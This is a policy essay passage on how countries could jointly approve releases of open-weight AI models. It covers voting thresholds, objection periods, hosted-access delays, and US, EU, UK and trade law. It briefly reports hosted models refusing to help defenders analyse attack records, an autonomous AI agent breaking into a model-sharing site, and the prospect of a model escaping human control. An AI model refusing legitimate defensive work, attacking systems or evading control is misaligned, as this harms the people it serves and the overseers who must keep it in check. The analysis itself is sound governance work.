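The first argument for a single-approval rule is speed. If each review takes three weeks and ten regulators work one after another, approval takes 30 weeks. The regulators could all work at once, but then ten institutes would have to test every model, and few countries have an institute that could do so.

Competition between regulators also protects developers from a regulator that is slow, overcautious or too close to their rivals. Under a single-approval rule, a developer could apply to another regulator, whereas under a veto rule that one regulator could keep a good model from the whole world.

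Withholding a useful tool can also do harm. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions with leading hosted models, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 running on its own computers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, warns that this one case can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders. Still, a regulator that had blocked GLM-5.2 because it was good at hacking would have kept it from the people responding to this attack.

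Commey argues more broadly that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a similar one elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service may steal the weights, train its own model or use another country's release, but a small hospital probably can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model leaves defenders further behind. But Commey notes that publication helps amateur criminals, who have few other ways to get such a model.

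History also offers some support for letting one approval be enough. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people who defied the majority have often done great good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a habit of deferring to the group might not have improved history overall, but suggest that people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. The examples are also a poor guide to open weights, which can't be recalled once released, whereas other doctors could test Semmelweis's advice and drop it if it failed.

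### The case for a veto

A veto gives a say to everyone who would bear the harm. Once Canada has approved an open-weight model, a refusal by Japan protects almost nobody in Japan, because people there can still download it. A rule that lets Canada's approval override Japan's refusal is hard to justify to the Japanese public.

The two errors also differ in how easily governments can correct them. If regulators wrongly block a model, they can test it again and approve it the next month. The public loses about a month of the model's benefits, which may be considerable. But nobody can take back weights that a regulator wrongly allowed a developer to publish.

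*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the problem. Institutions manage the curse this way in much of ordinary life. Armstrong thinks they are least reliable for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and named future AI as all three. An open-weight release has no later stage at which somebody else can stop it.

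Biological weapons are the clearest example. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that it would be irresponsible to publish the weights of any model that could create weapons of mass destruction.

Some open models may already be close to human experts in practical laboratory knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of this knowledge that OpenAI ran before publishing an open-weight model in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and the top models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Blocking another such model may achieve little when similar ones are already public. This is a fair argument for accepting a single approval when a model only matches existing ones, but it doesn't justify letting one regulator approve a much more capable model.

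### Vetoes in practice

Countries often use vetoes to serve their national interests. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues note that the Soviet Union often used this power in the early years to keep new countries out of the UN. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the war in Syria.

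The countries that cast these vetoes usually say they are acting for the common good. In 2011 the United States defended its veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by saying the resolution would hinder peace talks. Some of these explanations may be sincere, which makes abuse hard to prove. A government that wanted to protect its own AI companies could likewise block a foreign open-weight model and cite the risk of biological weapons. The aircraft dispute between the United States and Canada showed how easily trade interests get mixed up with safety decisions.

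If any member can block a release, one self-interested member can ruin the scheme. It could block every open model that competes with its own companies, however careful the other members are. It could also offer to withdraw an objection in return for something unrelated, such as a lower tariff.

Other bodies avoid deadlock by limiting what one member can block. The Common Criteria members lowered their ceiling on security certificates despite two objections. The European Commission can settle drug disputes that EU countries can't resolve themselves, and having such a fallback makes a consensus rule much easier to accept.

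### How many approvals should a release need?

Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of required approvals rises with the harm from accepting bad projects and with the share of projects that are bad. It also rises with the size of the committee, but by less than one for each new member. Suppose safe and dangerous models are equally common, and the ten regulators have the original error rates. Their formula gives five approvals if a false approval does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, and six if it does 1,000 times as much. Letting any one regulator block a release would make sense only if a false approval did more than 20 billion times as much harm.

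These results favour a simple majority, but they assume independent errors. If the regulators share half of their errors, at least 2.5% of dangerous models get through under every rule. If releasing a dangerous model does 1,000 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, the expected harm from that 2.5% is 25 times the benefit of releasing every safe model. The regulators would then do better to release nothing until they had improved their tests.

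The economist Martin Weitzman reached a different answer in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). He considered a country that could cheaply cool the whole planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Countries in his model want different amounts of cooling because the climate affects them differently, not because some misjudge the facts. The best voting rule then follows directly from how bad too much cooling is compared with too little. If too much is three times as bad, an increase should need three-quarters of the votes.

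With ten AI regulators, Weitzman's rule would require eight approvals if a false approval were three times as bad as a false rejection, and all ten if it were 100 times as bad. Weitzman's rule differs so much from Sah and Stiglitz's because extra opinions help correct random mistakes but don't settle disagreements about what people want. Regulators that disagree about whether a model can design a virus should test it again. If they agree about the facts but not about how much risk is acceptable, requiring many approvals is fairer to those who would bear a risk they had refused.

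Weitzman's proposal has a safeguard that open weights can't have. Any quarter of the votes could reduce the cooling later.

Members would also have to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting the vote to those able to take the action, but point out that this may exclude millions of people the action affects. Only a few countries have developers that can train a frontier model, but hackers could use one against any country. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest excluding anyone who intends to act whatever the result. A government that wouldn't stop its own developers after losing a vote should not have a vote on what other members' developers may publish.

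### Objection periods and arbitration

A fixed objection period would give other members a chance to stop a mistaken approval without making each repeat the whole assessment. Suppose Canada approves a model. The other nine members would get its report and access to the weights, and would have 30 days to object. If none did, the developer could publish. The 30 days should start only when members can test the model, because otherwise a developer could use up most of the period by sending the files late.

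Thirty days is short, but the British and American institutes published useful results on Kimi K3 only a week after it became available as a hosted service. Countries without testers could ask a partner to look at a particular risk. Silence from such a country would not be evidence that the model is safe, so the scheme should also name at least two institutes that must report before the period ends.

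Members would have to protect the weights during this time. If ten governments each held a copy and each had a 1% chance of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10%. Letting foreign testers work on the lead regulator's computers would be safer than sending the weights to every government.

A member should be able to object to a release only by identifying a serious risk, much as EU countries can with drugs. For example, Japan might report that the model had helped its testers plan a biological attack more effectively than any model already available to download. Japan would have to hand over the evidence, and an independent laboratory could repeat the steps on the same weights. Japan could not object on the grounds that the model's output insulted its government or that the model threatened a Japanese company's sales. Those would be matters for Japanese law on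 services offered in Japan.

The developer would then have to wait for a panel to rule on the objection. Suppose each model has one lead regulator, the panel is right nine times out of ten, and regulators have the original error rates and make mistakes independently. The scheme would then let through about 0.5% of dangerous models and block about 15.5% of safe ones. Most of those safe models would be blocked because the lead regulator had wrongly refused them, and appeals could reverse some of these refusals. The scheme is much better than either extreme rule. It is less accurate than requiring five approvals, but most models would need only one full assessment.

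Arbitration can't help if no regulator objects. If all ten trusted the same faulty test, the panel would never see the case. Arbitration would also work badly for dangers that testers can't yet demonstrate. A regulator with good reason to worry that a model would try to escape human control might be unable to prove it within 30 days.

### More approvals for more capable models

The scheme could require more approvals for more dangerous models. A small model that does nothing new might need one approval, one that hacks better than any open model might need three, and one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might need eight. This follows Sah and Stiglitz's result that a committee should require more agreement when mistakes are more serious. Li and Hai found something similar with AI judges. About four-fifths of the improvement they achieved came from setting the threshold according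 to how serious each error would be, instead of always using a majority. The rest came from allowing for shared mistakes.

Developers would have an incentive to make a model look weak enough for a lower category, and the lead regulator might also place it too low by mistake. Any member that could show the model was more capable than its category allowed should therefore be able to move it up. This would only mean more tests, so an unfounded request would do less damage than a veto.

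### Hosted access first

A developer could also offer a model as a hosted service for some time before publishing its weights. Regulators would learn how people use it, defenders could use it to look for flaws in their own software, and the developer could still withdraw it. Commey notes that OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019 to publish the largest version, while Moonshot published K3's weights after 11 days.

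Commey gives a formula for how likely such a delay is to succeed. A delay succeeds if defenders put protections in place before attackers get a similar model elsewhere and before the weights become public. In Commey's illustrative case, defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. An 11-day delay would then succeed about 7% of the time, a 90-day delay 41%, and a delay as long as GPT-2's 66%. But if defenders needed two years and attackers three months, even an unlimited delay would succeed 11% of the time.

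The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of its value. Commey recommends tying release to specific achievements, such as tested fixes for the flaws the model has found. Regulators could also set a maximum delay, so that a slow software company couldn't hold up a release forever.

Commey also compared permanent hosting, a period of early access for defenders, and immediate release with or without safeguards. Each was best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, more than any other option, followed by early access for defenders in 31%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they changed a good deal when Commey widened the range of assumptions. Permanent hosting did best when misuse was severe and attackers were slow to find a substitute.

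Hosted access shows less about what users could do by modifying the weights, so it can't replace tests of modified models. It also burdens developers that can't afford to serve many users. A scheme could let them use an approved cloud provider during the waiting period.

### Matching the rule to the risk

| Kind of risk | Suitable rule | If members miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm, or abilities that existing open models already have | One approval, from a regulator that the scheme assigns | The developer may publish |
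| Hacking ability well above that of existing open models | Hosted access first, then an objection period with arbitration | The developer may publish, unless an objection is pending |
| Substantial help with biological weapons | Eight approvals out of ten, based on at least two different test methods | The weights stay private |
| Serious dangers that testers can't yet measure | Hosted access until better tests exist | The weights stay private |

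The faster procedure suits models with hacking capabilities because waiting too long would deny defenders a useful tool that attackers may soon get anyway, sometimes from outside the scheme. Defences against biological attacks take much longer to build, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people, so wrongly refusing more releases is easier to justify for models with biological capabilities.

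The rule for dangers that nobody can measure is the most open to abuse, because a cautious regulator could claim that almost any frontier model poses one, and critics would reasonably call that a ban. Members that invoke the rule should have to name the danger, explain why this model is more likely to pose it than models already public, and review the decision every few months. But members should not settle such a case by counting approvals, because without a working test, approval from ten regulators is little more informative than approval from one.

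## What legal powers would a recognition agreement need?

A government can recognise a foreign approval only if its own law requires an approval. When German authorities accept an FDA inspection, it replaces one they would otherwise carry out under EU law. The United States, the EU and Britain don't require approval before a developer publishes a model's weights, so a foreign approval would have no legal effect there. Each would have to create the requirement and then let a foreign decision satisfy it. This would be hardest in the United States, where publishing weights may count as free speech. World trade rules mostly encourage recognition, though they may not cover weights.

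### What Congress would have to pass

American drug law requires approval of new drugs, and since 2012 it has also allowed the FDA to recognise foreign governments' factory inspections if the FDA first finds those governments capable of inspecting to American requirements. An AI law would likewise have to require a regulator's permission for some releases and specify whose work that regulator may accept, and the June 2026 order does neither.

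The president probably can't make a recognition agreement without Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect the executive branch to have clear authority from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that licensing AI models would therefore need new legislation. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. According to Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, that decision may affect executive power well beyond trade. The dissenting justices would not have applied the doctrine in foreign affairs, as *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* explains. A president could use their reasoning to defend an AI agreement with other countries, but courts might strike down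 an agreement that relies on a dissent.

Of the proposals pending in late 2026, a Senate draft came closest to requiring release approval. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A power to block is weaker than an approval requirement because the developer can release the model if officials do nothing.

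Other bills would give foreign regulators less to recognise. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A foreign audit might satisfy such a law, but the law would produce no release decision for foreign regulators to accept. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could work only for hosted models.

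Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants Congress to require pre-release review, including for open-weight models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that exempting them removes an incentive for China to cooperate. An exemption would also give China little reason to seek recognition for those models, since they would not need American approval. Brazil, by contrast, has a reason to negotiate with the FAA because Embraer needs American certificates.

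Congress would also have to decide what happens to state laws. If California could still refuse a model that the federal government had accepted from Britain, the British approval would be much less useful. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and a bipartisan House draft from June would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups including ARI asked the Senate to let states go further than federal law. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, who annotated OpenAI's blueprint, warns that if Congress cancels state laws before federal testers have working methods, nobody will be regulating frontier models in the meantime.

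### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. If publishing model weights is speech, a licensing scheme is a prior restraint. American courts distrust prior restraints because they let the government control speech before it is published. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or model weights are speech.

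The best-known case concerned Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The government treated it as an arms export that needed a licence. Lower courts sided with Bernstein, partly because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, but they did not extend free-speech protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think a model's weights resemble object code, since engineers don't discuss those billions of numbers one by one. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people do write and discuss.

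In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein similarly argue that a safety law regulates what weights do. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. But a regulator that set impossible standards, or rejected developers' safety claims without reading them, might lose in court.

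Michel Paradis makes a serious case for the opposing view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He points out that developers choose the text a model learns from, much as an editor chooses articles. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do much of the curating. Paradis also doubts that it matters whether people can read the weights, because a digital photograph is a string of numbers too until a computer decodes it. He would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Few laws pass this test, though he accepts that some national security laws have.

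The comparison with a photograph is limited, because an image file decodes into the picture somebody took, while a model can give answers its developer never thought of. But even a court that rejected the comparison might object to the tests. A regulator finds out whether a model can help with biological weapons largely by reading its output, so Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would call the test a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny.

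The government might still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. This precedent fits biological weapons fairly well. The danger that a model might someday escape human control is more speculative, so a judge could reasonably want more evidence.

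*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. This is sensible because adding the protections would do much less harm to the scheme than having a court strike down the whole law two years after it takes effect.

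### What a licensing scheme would need to survive

Mark and Scher take four safeguards from earlier cases on licensing speech. The law must set clear standards for refusal, the regulator must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must prove that refusal is justified. A court might relax these requirements if it considered the scheme content-neutral.

The law could set a clear standard by allowing refusal if testers showed that a model gave an amateur much more help with a biological weapon than any model already public. Simply calling a model "unsafe" would not be enough. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" in several places without defining it. She compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

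The burden of proof is a bigger problem. A drug company must show that its product is safe, but if weights are speech, the American regulator would have to show that the model is dangerous. The strictest options for an international scheme would then be the easiest to challenge in court. These include keeping weights private whenever regulators miss a deadline, and withholding a model because of a danger nobody can yet measure. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a decision within, say, 60 days, after which the developer could publish unless a judge extended the deadline.

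Under American law, a regulator could therefore accept a foreign approval much more easily than a foreign refusal. Accepting a British approval would not stop the developer from publishing anything. But if a British objection automatically blocked an American developer, an American court would have to review a decision made by officials outside its jurisdiction, perhaps based on secret evidence. A safer design would let Britain submit its evidence and leave any refusal to the American regulator, which could then defend it in court.

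Foreign developers have weaker rights, but their American users have rights of their own. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist literature, because it burdened the recipients. Someone who wanted to download a Chinese model could make a similar argument. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) says that even rules that only require disclosure could end up in court, and describes California's law as an early test.

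### What the EU and Britain would have to change

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets foreign bodies assess some high-risk systems for the European market if their country has an agreement with the EU and the bodies meet European requirements or equivalent ones. A Canadian body, for example, would apply European rules, so the EU would trust Canadian assessors without accepting Canada's own approvals.

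Article 39 of the EU AI Act doesn't help with general-purpose models because the Act doesn't require a conformity assessment for them, so a foreign institute would have no European certificate to issue. To join a recognition scheme, the EU would have to amend the Act to require approval before certain releases, choose an authority to grant it, and write an equivalent of Article 39 for these models. Until then, the Commission could use foreign test results as evidence without any new law.

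The Act gives open-source developers only limited exemptions. A developer qualifies if its licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if the developer publishes the weights with information about the model's design and use. It can then skip some technical documents, and a foreign developer need not appoint a representative in the EU. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions end if the model poses a systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold for systemic risk may argue that the model poses no such risk, but the Commission decides.

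These duties largely do not apply to modified copies. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a provider only after using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Because the law would rarely require anyone to assess the modified copy, a European release approval would have to cover what others could easily turn the model into.

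Britain has almost none of the powers it would need. Parliament would have to authorise the AI Security Institute, or a new regulator, to demand access to models before release, block their release and rely on foreign findings. A 2025 Act already lets ministers treat goods that meet certain EU requirements as meeting British ones, but it covers tangible products. Free speech would be a smaller obstacle than in America because British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament. Human rights law would still require restrictions on expression to be proportionate.

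### World trade rules

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers product rules and related tests. Governments must consider accepting foreign rules that achieve the same aims as their own. They must also accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they judge the foreign procedures to be as reliable as their own. The agreement also encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition.

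WTO rules give some protection to countries left out of a recognition agreement. Members generally may not treat a product worse because of where it comes from, so a rule that accepts only allies' approvals would be harder to defend than one based on the testers' skill. Under the WTO's services agreement, a country that recognises another's licences for service suppliers must also give other interested members a chance to negotiate similar terms. If this applied to AI and Britain recognised American approvals, Britain would have to let Brazil negotiate for the same treatment, but could still refuse if the evidence didn't support recognition.

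Neither agreement clearly covers open weights. A hard drive containing weights is a good, and access to a hosted model is a service, but WTO members have never agreed on how to classify a downloaded file. A free download may not count as trade. If weights are goods, refusing to approve a release might count as an export restriction, because it also keeps the model from people abroad. WTO rules usually forbid such restrictions.

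Governments could then rely on exceptions for protecting life and health or essential security interests. The United States maintains that each country decides for itself when its security is at stake. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, and held that it could check whether an international emergency existed. But the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Trade law is therefore unlikely to stop a carefully designed AI scheme, and it would offer little practical help to a country excluded by a poorly designed one.

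### Confidentiality and liability

Regulators would have to exchange unreleased weights, trade secrets and instructions for removing safeguards. Drug regulators also had to share confidential information, though it was less sensitive. American law lets the FDA share trade secrets from inspections only with governments that it has certified as able to protect them, and since 2017 the FDA has been able to send complete inspection reports to the EU. The AI Act also permits the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement.

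An AI agreement should name who may hold the weights, forbid those holders from passing anything to domestic companies, and require them to report leaks immediately. It should also protect the material from freedom-of-information requests. However, it can't keep all the evidence from the developer, because the developer would need it to challenge a refusal in court. Judges could examine the most dangerous details in private and give the developer's lawyers restricted access.

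Someone harmed after a wrong approval would probably get nothing from the regulator. In 1973 a fire on a Boeing 707 killed most of the people on board near Paris. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that victims couldn't sue the American government over the FAA's certification of the plane, because the law protects this kind of official judgement from lawsuits. American law also bars most claims against the government for injuries that occur abroad, so a Japanese hospital would have little chance of compensation from it for a model that American officials wrongly approved.

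The agreement could make the approving state pay when an attacker uses the model to cause harm, as a 1972 treaty makes a state pay when a space object it launched causes damage on the ground. This would encourage careful testing, but few governments would accept unlimited liability, and a victim would struggle to prove that the attacker had used this model and would have failed with another. A common fund paid for by developers would be easier to agree on.

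National laws should also specify whether approval protects the developer from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval shielded the makers of certain medical devices from many state claims, but a year later it refused similar protection to a drug company over its warning label. OpenAI's blueprint would hold developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket protection. Without such a rule, a developer might seek approval from a lenient foreign regulator mainly as a defence in court.

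### Treaty or executive agreement

An American president can make an international agreement in three ways.

| Form | Who must consent | Use for AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | Lasting commitments, though companies may not be bound until Congress passes a law |
| Executive agreement under a statute | A majority in both houses, for the statute | Recognition of foreign findings, with powers and penalties set by Congress |
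| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | Nobody else | Joint tests and exchange of information |

A recognition agreement can't override the First Amendment, since the Supreme Court held in 1957 that the Constitution prevails over international agreements. In 2008 it held that if a treaty isn't binding domestic law by itself, the president can't make it so without Congress. A statute followed by an executive agreement is probably the best choice. It needs fewer Senate votes than a treaty, and regulators could revise the technical annexes as tests improve, as aviation authorities already do.

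The European Commission would negotiate for the EU with permission from the member states' governments, and the European Parliament would probably have to consent to the agreement. The British government can normally ratify a treaty only after laying it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and it would also need an Act if the treaty changed domestic law. A memorandum of understanding would avoid these steps, but it couldn't oblige a regulator to accept the other side's approvals.

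The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States lets either side leave on six months' notice. This is too long for AI, since Moonshot released two leading open-weight models within about four months. A member should be able to suspend recognition immediately, and the suspension should cover every approved model whose weights are still private. To discourage members from using suspension as a bargaining tool in trade disputes, it could lapse after 14 days unless the member shows its evidence to the others. A developer that had already published under a valid approval should not face penalties for the release itself. A member that leaves should have to delete any unreleased weights it holds and remain bound by its duty of confidentiality.
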